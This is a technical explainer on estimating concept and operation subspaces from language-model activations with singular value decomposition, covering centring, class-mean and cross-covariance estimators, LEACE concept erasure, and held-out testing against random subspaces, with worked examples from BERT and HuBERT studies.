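# Estimating concept and operation subspaces from model activations with singular value decomposition, and testing them against random subspaces

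## Activations, subspaces and the singular value decomposition

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, to explain that output. They often claim that a language model represents a concept, such as gender, or an operation, such as negating a sentence, along a few directions in the space of activations. They commonly find these directions with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool from linear algebra, and support the claim by showing that random directions do worse. How much this comparison proves depends on how well random directions could have done anyway. That depends on the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, which is unfamiliar to most people.

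### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector that comes in. It computes an output of the same length and adds it on. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, write the step from one layer to the next as

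h_next = h + Att(h) + MLP(h + Att(h)),

where h is one token's vector on entry to the layer. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, a vector of d numbers. Researchers who want a single vector for a whole sentence often take the activation at the last token, since attention lets that position gather information from all the earlier ones.

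The length d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Interpretability researchers usually work with models between these sizes, such as Google's Gemma-2B (d = 2,048) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096). In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) give a typical d of about 5,000 for the six models they compared, which have 6 to 32 billion parameters.

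We have little reason to expect the 1,207th of those numbers to mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the weight matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In practice, some coordinates do stand out. In *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, Anthropic researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Still, the rotation argument explains why people search for directions, which are weighted combinations of all d coordinates, instead of reading coordinates one at a time.

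It also makes sense to look for several directions at once. A single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other, and what a head writes stays there until a later layer removes it. But the stream has limited room, since one MLP block usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and a model has dozens of these blocks. The superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. If that is right, the directions that carry one concept will usually carry some information about others too.

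### Projection and capture

A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding k chosen directions. A line through the origin has k = 1 and a plane through the origin has k = 2. If none of the chosen directions is redundant, they form a basis of the subspace, and k is its dimension, or rank. The basis is orthonormal if every direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Any subspace of dimension 2 or more has infinitely many orthonormal bases, just as one can rotate the axes on a sheet of graph paper without changing the sheet. So a subspace can be meaningful even when the particular basis vectors a program returns are arbitrary.

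The projection of an activation x onto a subspace is the part of x that lies inside it. With an orthonormal basis v₁, …, vₖ, the recipe is to take the dot product of x with each basis vector and add up the results:

Px = (x·v₁)v₁ + … + (x·vₖ)vₖ.

The difference x − Px is perpendicular to the subspace, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of x (the sum of its squared coordinates) equals ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖². Capture is the fraction of this squared length that lies inside the subspace, ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖². For example, if x = (3, 4, 12) and the subspace is the plane spanned by the first two axes, the projection Px is (3, 4, 0). The squared length of x is 9 + 16 + 144 = 169 and that of Px is 9 + 16 = 25, so the capture is 25/169, or about 15%.

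Capture on a single direction is the square of the cosine, so a vector whose cosine with a direction is 0.3 has a capture of only 0.09 on it. The same data can therefore look more impressive when a paper reports cosines instead of capture. Adding a direction to a subspace can never lower its capture, and at k = d the capture is always 100%, so a capture figure is hard to interpret without k and d.

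### What the SVD computes

Suppose the rows of an n × d matrix A are n recorded activations, each a point in d-dimensional space. The textbook chapter *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* defines the closest line through the origin as the one with the smallest sum of squared perpendicular distances to these points. Since each point's squared distance to the origin is fixed, minimising this sum is the same as maximising the sum of squared projections onto the line. For a line along a unit vector v, the sum of squared projections is ‖Av‖². The unit vector v₁ that maximises it is the first right singular vector, and it gives the direction of the closest line. The length ‖Av₁‖ is the first singular value, σ₁, and its square is the total squared length, often called energy, of the activations along v₁.

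The second right singular vector, v₂, is the best direction among those perpendicular to v₁, the third is the best among those perpendicular to both, and so on until nothing remains. One might worry that choosing directions greedily, one at a time, would miss a better pair or triple. It doesn't: a short proof by induction shows that the first k vectors span the best-fitting k-dimensional subspace for every k. The full factorisation is

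A = UDVᵀ,

where the columns of V are the right singular vectors, D is a diagonal matrix of singular values in descending order, and the columns of U record how strongly each of the n activations loads on each direction.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the rows of A be (4, 4), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with squared lengths 32, 4 and 4, or 40 in all. The best line runs along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The first row lies on it entirely and contributes 32, and the other two contribute 2 each, so σ₁² = 36. The perpendicular diagonal takes the remaining 4. One direction thus captures 90% of the energy in the matrix. In general the squared singular values add up to the sum of all squared entries of A, and the top k directions capture

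(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

of it. Replacing every row with its projection onto those k directions gives the best rank-k approximation, the matrix closest to A among all matrices whose rows fit in k dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an SVD of centred data, meaning that the average row has been subtracted from every row. The right singular vectors are then the principal components, and each squared singular value divided by n − 1 is the variance along its component. Without centring, the singular values also reflect the distance of the mean from the origin, which matters a good deal for activations. Real activations are concentrated in a small part of their space. Lee and Vijayan scaled their activations to unit length, centred them and found that 30 principal components, well under 1% of the available dimensions, accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance, depending on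 the model and task.

The SVD does not use labels. It finds the directions with the most energy in a matrix, and whether those directions relate to gender or negation depends on how the researcher built the matrix. It returns an ordered list of directions for any matrix, even pure noise, and the singular values are sorted, so the first is always the largest. With few rows the fit is trivial, because any ten vectors lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions.

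### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained to predict a label from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the label is decodable, and the probe's weight vector gives a candidate direction for the concept. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 short descriptions for each of 16 concepts (such as "bird"), half of them examples of the concept, and trained 1,000 probes per concept on random subsets of 2,000 descriptions. They treated the resulting weight vectors as a distribution around an average, reasoning that a single vector varies too much with the data and the training run. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* that a direction learned from one prompt style or source dataset often fails on another.

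Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its output. It tests whether a direction affects the output, while a probe tests only whether information can be read from the activations, and the two tests can give different results. The share of a vector's squared length that a subspace captures can also be a poor guide to the subspace's effect on the output. In one experiment in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the part of a steering vector outside a selected subspace held 84.6% of the squared length but produced 1.0% of the effect on the model's answers.

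### From a gender direction to concept subspaces

The method is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used such differences to estimate a subspace. They took the differences for ten word pairs, among them she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, from 300-dimensional embeddings trained on Google News. The ten differences were not parallel, because words have other senses ("man the station", "to grandfather a regulation") and finite text adds noise. So they scaled each difference to length 1, computed principal components, and found that the first accounted for most of the variance. They called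 it the gender direction, and noted that in general a gender subspace could have more dimensions. To reduce bias, they took the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and subtracted their projection onto this direction.

As a baseline, they computed the same percentages for ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws. The variance fell off much more gradually from one component to the next, with no dominant first one. This contrast is good evidence that the ten differences have something in common, but it is no evidence that what they share is gender, because the differences for ten singular–plural pairs would presumably also have more concentrated variance than random vectors. To link the direction to gender, the paper uses crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female various occupations are. The ratings correlated at 0.51 with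 the occupations' positions along the she–he direction. The paper also tested single pairs on words that crowd workers had listed as gendered by definition. Checking whether a word's vector was closer to "she" or to "he" gave the right answer for 92% of these words. "Herself" and "himself" gave 93%, and the worst pair, Mary–John, gave 75%.

Researchers later extended the idea from word vectors to the activations inside networks. This became known as the linear representation hypothesis, which proposes that networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. An example in their survey shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that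 had learned the board game Othello. Probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. Other features need more than one dimension. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two. This is one reason to speak of concept subspaces, which are estimated to carry information about a property of the input.

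High dimensionality can also make an expected result look meaningful. Kiho Park and colleagues reported that the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular under a suitable measure of angle. As Lee and colleagues recount, later work weakened that evidence by observing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces this large.

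Decodability raises the same worry. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used two methods to estimate a gender subspace in BERT, an earlier text model from Google. The methods produced distinct subspaces, and a probe could read gender from either one as accurately as from the full activation. Neither could be "the" gender subspace, because the same information was also available in the other. A subspace from which a probe can read a label may therefore be unremarkable, since many others might allow the same, perhaps including ones not chosen for the purpose. Claiming that a subspace is special to a concept requires evidence that these other subspaces don't work as well.

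## Estimating a subspace from activations, step by step

Most of the work in estimating a subspace goes into building the matrix for the SVD. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Choose inputs that differ in the property of interest, preferably in matched pairs.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a component, which can be the residual stream or the output of one attention or MLP block.
3. Run the model on every input and record the activation there.
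4. Build a matrix from the activations, for example with one activation difference per row.
5. Subtract the average row from every row, or decide not to.
6. Compute the SVD.
7. Keep the first k right singular vectors, which form an orthonormal basis of the estimated subspace.
8. Test the subspace on inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

Choosing k is a separate problem. Most of the other steps rely on assumptions that can fail without visible signs.

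### Inputs, layer and token position

Suppose the operation is negation, and one pair consists of "The company hired new engineers" and "The company did not hire new engineers". Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, write the activation difference for such a pair as

Δᵢ = δ + εᵢ,

where δ is a shift that the operation causes in every pair, and εᵢ is variation specific to pair i that averages out to about zero. For δ to be the effect of negation, the two sentences must differ in negation and in nothing else. Here they don't quite manage it: the edit also adds "did", changes the form of the verb and makes the sentence longer. Side effects that vary from pair to pair end up in εᵢ and average out. A side effect that comes with every edit becomes part of δ, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. What helps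 is a different kind of pair, such as one that negates with "never" or "failed to", or a control edit that lengthens the sentence without negating it.

Translation has the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for the same maths problems in eleven languages. Translating a problem also changes its tokens and wording, and may change how the model represents the mathematics, so the paper calls what it measures "language-associated variation" rather than language.

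The choice of layer matters because an estimator can only find what the model has computed by that layer. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B learns a relation such as country–capital from twelve examples in its prompt. They ran the model on clean prompts and on corrupted ones (with shuffled answers, for instance), then copied the last token's residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. Copying had almost no effect up to layer 14, a visible effect from about layer 15 and a much stronger one after layer 21. They chose layer 30, the second to last. However, this test favours late layers, because the last token's activation at the final layer completely determines the next-token prediction. The test finds a layer where the information is present, which may be well after the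 layer where the model computed it.

Activations are usually taken at the last token, but "the last token" can be ambiguous. GLM-Z1-9B's chat template, for example, ends every prompt with a marker that opens the model's reasoning. Punglia and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.645 between the activations just before and just after this marker. They used the position after the marker and did not test whether their results would hold at the position before it.

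The last prompt token can't be used when a pair consists of one prompt with a good and a bad completion, because the activation there is identical for both and the difference is zero. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore records activations from within the completions but applies the resulting subspace at the end of the prompt or early in the answer. This assumes that the directions carry over from one position to the other, which the paper tests separately.

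### Which matrix to factorise

The same recorded activations can go into several different matrices, and each brings a different kind of variation to the top.

| Matrix | Variation that comes out on top | Largest possible dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, centred | Whatever varies most in the dataset | n − 1 or d, whichever is smaller |
| Means of C classes, centred | Stable differences between class averages | C − 1 |
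| Paired differences | Changes that recur across pairs, or are very large in a few | n or d, whichever is smaller |
| Cross-covariance with labels | Directions along which activations track the labels | Number of label columns |

Raw activations reflect the concept along with everything else in the text. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, wrote 324 short texts covering 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic, in six surface forms, including English prose, Python and mathematical notation. In five models, the distance between two activations depended far more on whether the texts shared a form (peak correlations of 0.43 to 0.53) than on whether they shared a concept (0.10 to 0.20). So an SVD of these activations would mostly find directions for surface form.

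To address this, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's activations over all its forms and instances, then ran PCA on the 18 averages. Within the top ten components, the correlation with concept in GPT-2 XL rose from 0.100 to 0.317, and the correlation with form fell to nearly zero. Some of that rise is automatic, because PCA selects the directions along which these averages vary most. Averaging cancels form only because every concept appears equally often in every form. If most of the modular arithmetic examples had been in Python, their average would have carried information about Python too.

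Class means leave out all the variation within a class, so two classes give only one direction, the line joining their means. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) proves this for conceptors, which are matrices that scale each direction according to how much the activations vary along it. A conceptor fitted to the two class means retains only the line between them, while one fitted to all the examples also includes every other direction in which the examples vary within a class. The same activations could therefore give a "gender subspace" of one dimension or twenty, depending on whether it is fitted to the means or to all the examples.

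Paired differences remove whatever the two members of a pair share, such as the topic, without needing balanced averages. The resulting subspace can also have more dimensions than there are classes. Punglia and colleagues compared an SVD of the eleven language means, which can give at most ten directions, with a PCA of each activation minus the average over all translations of the same problem. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, ten directions from the means captured 43.1% of the squared length of new translation differences, and ten from the PCA captured 47.9%. With 100 directions, the PCA captured 74.0%.

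A PCA of raw activations did surprisingly well on the same measure. On a second set of problems, it captured 26.5% in one model and 34.6% in another, slightly more than the language means did (24.0% and 32.8%). This is probably because every problem appears in eleven languages, so language is one of the main things that vary, and an SVD will find it without labels.

The cross-covariance uses the labels directly. Put the activations in an n × d matrix H and the labels in a matrix Y with n rows, and compute

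C = HᵀY / n.

The left singular vectors of C are directions in activation space. A direction along which activations vary a lot, but independently of the labels, contributes little to C and ranks low among the singular vectors. Tang and colleagues used this to keep the differences between relations and suppress the differences between entities such as France and Japan. Their labels were the vectors the model uses to score the correct answer's first token. Their formula gives a covariance only if H or Y has a mean of zero. Otherwise C also contains the product of the two means, which can dominate the first direction.

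If the labels are plain categories, each with its own column of zeros and ones, this is less of a new method than it looks. The column of the centred cross-covariance for class c works out as

p_c (μ_c − μ),

where p_c is the share of examples in the class, μ_c is the class mean and μ is the overall mean. These columns span the same subspace as the centred class means. Naowarat and colleagues list class means and cross-covariance as two separate estimators, but once both are centred they differ only in how much weight a common class gets. That affects the result only if the researcher drops some of the directions or leaves out a class.

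### What centring removes

For paired differences, the decision whether to centre can change the answer completely. Take four differences in three dimensions:

(3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 2, 0), (3, −2, 0).

The four rows (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (3, −2, 0) have mean (3, 0, 0) and vary only along the second axis. Without centring, the energy is 4 × 3² = 36 along the first axis and 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10 along the second, so the top direction is the first axis. Subtracting the mean turns the rows into (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0). The first axis now has no energy and the second still has 10, so the top direction is the second axis. A researcher who keeps only the top direction therefore gets perpendicular results with and without centring.

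The general rule is that for n differences with mean m, the energy along any unit vector v splits into two parts:

Σ (Δᵢ·v)² = n(m·v)² + Σ ((Δᵢ − m)·v)².

In the earlier model, centring removes the shared shift δ and leaves only the εᵢ, so the SVD describes how examples vary around the shift. The centred subspace can contain the shift only if the examples also vary along it, for instance because the edit moves some activations further than others.

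In real models, the subspace and the mean shift overlap only partly. He et al. studied when models call external tools unnecessarily. They took the differences between activations for undesirable and desirable completions, centred them and kept eight directions. These directions captured 79.6% of the squared length of the mean shift, which is what the differences have in common, in Gemma-3-4B, 62.1% in Qwen3-4B and 43.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

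For that model they also tried a basis of the same size, made of the mean shift scaled to length 1 and seven centred directions perpendicular to it. They used each subspace to adjust the model's final activation just before the model converts it into scores for the next token. Accuracy in deciding whether to call a tool rose from 65.6% with the centred basis to 66.8% with the one that included the mean shift, and the model kept 97.5% of necessary tool calls, up from 94.0%. These gains are small and come from the one model and task where centring had lost the most, so they are weak evidence about other cases.

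The shared shift is useful for studying what an operation does on average, or for producing the same effect by steering. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean shift to the unedited activations brings them closer to their edited partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. They also point out that if every difference is the same vector, the mean recovers it exactly, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary. In their tests on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, steering with the mean shift beat steering with the first principal component of the differences on all seven behaviours. For example, accuracy on refusal was 90% with the mean shift and 64% with the principal component, and accuracy on self-awareness was 80% and 32%. Their analysis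 treats PCA as centred, so some of this gap may be due to the centring rather than to PCA itself.

A simple way to run a centred PCA without losing the shift is to reverse some of the differences so that they average to about zero. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, and *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses half of its 4,000 pairs. Reversing the last two rows of the example gives (−3, −2, 0) and (−3, 2, 0). The average is now zero, so centring changes nothing, and the energies are still 36 and 10.

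The steering software described in *EasySteer* (2025) has an option with the same effect, which subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving half the difference and its negative. Another option applies PCA to the differences. If the PCA routine centres its input, as standard ones do, the two options can return perpendicular directions for the same pairs.

In other cases the shared shift is a nuisance. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to search for a truth direction using pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The activation difference for every pair includes the contrast between the words "Yes" and "No", but the researchers wanted only the part that depends on which answer is right. One can write the difference for question i as c + sᵢt, where c is the shared contrast, t is the truth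 direction, and sᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if it isn't.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) explains that the method subtracts the average of the "Yes" activations and the average of the "No" activations to remove c. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, this leaves ±t, which PCA can find. If "Yes" were correct for 90% of them, the average of sᵢ would be 0.8, and centring would also remove 64% of the energy along t. Even with balanced questions, the most prominent remaining feature need not be truth, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns.

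It is often safest to report the mean shift and the centred subspace separately, along with how much of the mean shift the subspace captures. It also helps to report the mean shift's share of the total energy, which is 36/46, or 78%, in the four-row example. Pure noise would give a share of about 1/n, which is 25% for four rows and 0.3% for 300, so with enough pairs even a modest share is evidence of a common effect.

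### Large coordinates, unequal rows and unstable directions

A few very large activation values can dominate the SVD. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. These values occur mostly at one token position, usually the first, and barely change between inputs. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies them as the main reason activations in middle layers collapse onto a few dominant singular directions.

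Models differ a lot in how large their activations get and how concentrated the variance is. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance in some middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share of the variance.

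A coordinate of 8,000 adds 64 million to an activation's squared length, while 2,000 coordinates of size 1 add only 2,000 in total. Centring or taking differences removes the constant part, but if the large coordinate varies by 1%, or 80, it still adds 6,400, more than all the others together. So it makes sense to leave out the first token and check whether the top singular vectors point along single coordinates.

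Numerical precision also drops. In bfloat16, a compact number format that many models use, neighbouring numbers just below 8,000 are 32 apart. He and colleagues ran their models in this format but computed the differences and the SVD in the more precise float32. This avoids further rounding but can't restore the precision lost when the model ran.

One could also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but that changes which directions have high variance. No scale is clearly right. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* points out that one can stretch a direction without changing the model's behaviour, as long as later layers compensate. High variance along a direction is therefore weak evidence that it is important to the model.

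Rows can also differ in length. The SVD maximises a sum of squares, so a difference that is three times as long as another counts nine times as much. Scaling every row to length 1 prevents a few unusually long differences from dominating the result. Punglia and colleagues did this for their PCA, and *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering concepts, also normalises the differences before PCA. The drawback is that a pair the edit barely affected, whose difference is mostly noise, then counts as much as a pair with a clear effect. The order of the steps also matters, because if the rows are scaled first, centring removes the average of the unit-length rows, which is generally not parallel to the mean shift.

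The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since v and −v fit the data equally well. The sign doesn't affect projection onto the subspace, but steering along −v could do the opposite of what the researcher intended. *EasySteer* fixes the sign by comparing the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto v, and flips v if the negative average is higher. This rule fails when v is perpendicular to the mean shift, because the two averages are then equal, as in the centred version of the four-row example.

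The order of the singular vectors can also be unreliable, because noise can rotate them when their singular values are close. If two directions have energies of 36 and 10, and sampling noise adds a cross-term of 1 between them, the top singular vector turns by about 2 degrees. If the energies are 10 and 9, the same noise turns it by about 32 degrees. The plane containing both directions can stay almost fixed while the vectors rotate within it. So when two singular values are close, one should keep both directions or neither, and avoid interpreting "the second component" on its own.

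### Choosing settings and testing on held-out data

Subspaces and probes both fit the data used to estimate them better than they fit new data, so each needs its own examples. Naowarat and colleagues used separate parts of their data to estimate the subspace, train the probe and compute the scores. Related examples have to stay in the same part of the split. Punglia and colleagues kept all translations of a problem together, because a subspace estimated from translations of the test problems could have scored better on them than on new problems.

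A test on a different dataset is stricter. When Punglia and colleagues tested on grade-school problems instead of held-out competition problems, the share captured by their ten PCA directions in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 47.9% to 35.2%, even though they had estimated the directions for the grade-school test from twice as many problems.

Choosing the layer is also part of the estimation. If a model had 30 equally good layers, and the accuracy measured at each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best layer would score about 4 points above the true value by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. If the estimated subspace is scored at its best layer, each random subspace should also be scored at its own best layer.

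He and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing their settings on a development set and reporting results on a separate test set. Punglia and colleagues instead tried 37 ways of editing language directions during generation and picked the best one on the same 250 problems they used to evaluate it. It raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.62% to 64.22%, but they acknowledge that the gain needs confirmation on new data.

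## Different estimators and the information they leave outside

A probe's accuracy inside a subspace doesn't measure what information lies outside the subspace or what else lies inside it. Two distinct gender subspaces in BERT could therefore both pass a test based on probe accuracy. Naowarat and colleagues, who found these subspaces, propose four measures to capture what probe accuracy misses.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

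If gender is the concept of interest and profession is another concept in the same texts, we can split each activation into parts inside and outside the estimated gender subspace and train separate probes on each. Retention is a gender probe's accuracy inside the subspace, and leakage is a gender probe's accuracy outside it. Purity is a profession probe's error rate inside the subspace, and interference is a profession probe's error rate outside it.

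A subspace with high retention and low leakage contains the concept. If it also has high purity and low interference, it is disentangled from the other concept, meaning that it carries little information about profession and that removing it does little damage to profession.

A projection can't add information, so a probe on either part should do about as well as a probe on the full activation at best. At worst, it can always guess the most common class. For the gender subspace in BERT, these two limits are:

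| Measure | What the probe predicts, and where | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Gender, inside (accuracy) | 99.1% | 53.5% |
| Leakage | Gender, outside (accuracy) | 53.5% | 99.1% |
| Purity | Profession, inside (error rate) | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Interference | Profession, outside (error rate) | 25.3% | 70.0% |

No single measure is enough to evaluate a subspace. For example, a subspace that carries no information has perfect purity, and a one-dimensional gender subspace has high purity almost automatically, because a single number can hardly distinguish the 28 professions in the dataset.

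### Directions for reading and directions for erasing

The paper compares five estimators, all of which use the labels:

- Logistic regression takes the weight vectors of a probe, one per class, as the basis.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions with the highest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them.
- The centroid method applies the SVD to the class means.
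- The covariance method applies the SVD to the cross-covariance between activations and labels.
- LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also starts from the cross-covariance but takes the correlations between activation coordinates into account.

The centroid and covariance methods are nearly the same once both are centred. Logistic regression and LDA instead find directions that predict the label well, which need not be the directions along which the class averages differ.

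A subspace estimated from class means can leave out information that helps recover the label. Suppose each activation is (y + n, n), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the classes are equally common, and n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only along the first axis. But the best direction for reading the label is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves y.

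| Method | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Project onto the reading direction, (1, −1) | 100% | 69% |
| Project onto the mean difference, (1, 0) | 84% | 50% |
| LEACE | 100% | 50% |

Projecting onto the reading direction retains the label perfectly, but the remainder is proportional to y + 2n, which still contains some information about the label. Projecting onto the mean difference leaves only noise outside, but the projected part also contains noise. LEACE avoids this tradeoff by using the reading direction to read the label and the mean difference to remove it. It subtracts the second coordinate from the first to get y, then subtracts (y, 0) from the activation, which leaves (n, n). This is an oblique projection, because the part it removes is not perpendicular to everything it can leave behind.

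*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe and colleagues, 2014) discussed how to interpret such weight vectors in brain imaging. In language models, the size of the problem varies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes trained on five overlapping portions of the same data. For the least similar pair, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, while the mean differences had a cosine of 0.99. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, the weight vector and the mean difference largely agreed, with an average cosine of 0.85, but a cosine of that size still leaves 28% of one vector's squared length outside the other's direction.

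### Why LEACE erases

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" direction follows from convexity and linearity. For any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing a probe's outputs with their average within each class never raises the expected loss. Because the probe is linear, that average is its output at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the probe therefore does no better than giving the same answer every time.

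To make the means coincide, LEACE computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, meaning that it rescales and rotates them so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Of all the linear maps (with a constant added) that make the class means equal, this one changes the activations least, in average squared distance.

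By the theorem, an estimator can choose among many subspaces with full retention, but each dataset has a unique smallest subspace to erase, the span of the centred class means. This is because a linear map removes all linear information about the labels only if it maps every difference between class means to zero. LEACE erases this subspace, as the covariance method does, but reads the label in the same way as LDA. We would therefore expect it to match the covariance method on leakage and LDA on retention, and in the experiments below it does, to within 0.1 percentage points.

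The guarantee covers only linear probes. A nonlinear classifier can still separate classes that have the same mean, for example when one class is split evenly between −1 and +1 along some direction and the other is always at 0.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied all five estimators to BERT activations for short biographies. They also tried a baseline with randomly drawn basis vectors. The purity and interference figures in the table are for the profession subspace, so they are error rates in predicting gender.

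| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| LDA | 99.3% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| Class centroids | 99.2% | 58.2% | 72.2% | 29.8% | 0.8% | 14.8% |
| Covariance | 99.1% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
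| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Random | 60.3% | 99.1% | 53.4% | 74.3% | 4.6% | 0.9% |

The subspaces from all five estimators retain gender information as well as the full activation does, but they differ in leakage, the gender information left outside the subspace. After the logistic-regression subspace is removed, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy, almost the same as before the removal. After the LEACE subspace is removed, the accuracy is 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender.

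The profession columns show that effective erasure of one concept can damage information about another. With LEACE, removing the profession subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while removing the logistic-regression subspace does no damage. A probe inside the subspaces from centroids and covariance gets gender wrong only 0.8% of the time, so these subspaces also contain gender almost completely. This is probably because some professions have far more women than others, so the average activations for professions differ partly in gender. The smallest subspace to erase is therefore unique for a given dataset, and it includes whatever correlates with the concept in that dataset.

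The measures for the gender subspace hardly show this overlap. With LEACE, the subspace's purity is at the maximum, and removing it raises the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. The gender subspace is a single direction, which can't hold much information about 28 professions, so the overlap shows up clearly only in the measures for the profession subspace.

Correlated concepts also limit what erasure can achieve. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays in which a chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. LEACE equalized the average activations with and without a tube, but a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that, when two yes-or-no labels are associated like this, keeping any linear information about the diagnosis means that information about the tube must remain either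 overall or among patients with the same diagnosis. They also point out that chance-level probe accuracy on the data used to fit LEACE is not evidence of successful erasure, because LEACE guarantees that result.

### Phones and speakers in speech

The three-way data split of Naowarat and colleagues matters because of this last point. Earlier work on erasure often estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same data.

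Their second experiment is a harder test. It uses HuBERT, a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of activations, and the concepts are the phone (the speech sound, in 39 classes) and the speaker. The same phones occur in all three parts of the data, but the 40 speakers used to estimate the subspace are different people from the 40 whose voices the probes had to tell apart. A speaker subspace can therefore succeed only if it captures how voices differ in general.

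For phones, LEACE had a retention of 82.6%, compared with 87.8% for the full activation. Its leakage was 29.6%, above the 7.8% from guessing the most common phone but below the 85.6% leakage for logistic regression. For speakers, LEACE had a retention of 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the full activation. Its leakage was 54.4%, so the probe did better outside the estimated speaker subspace than inside it.

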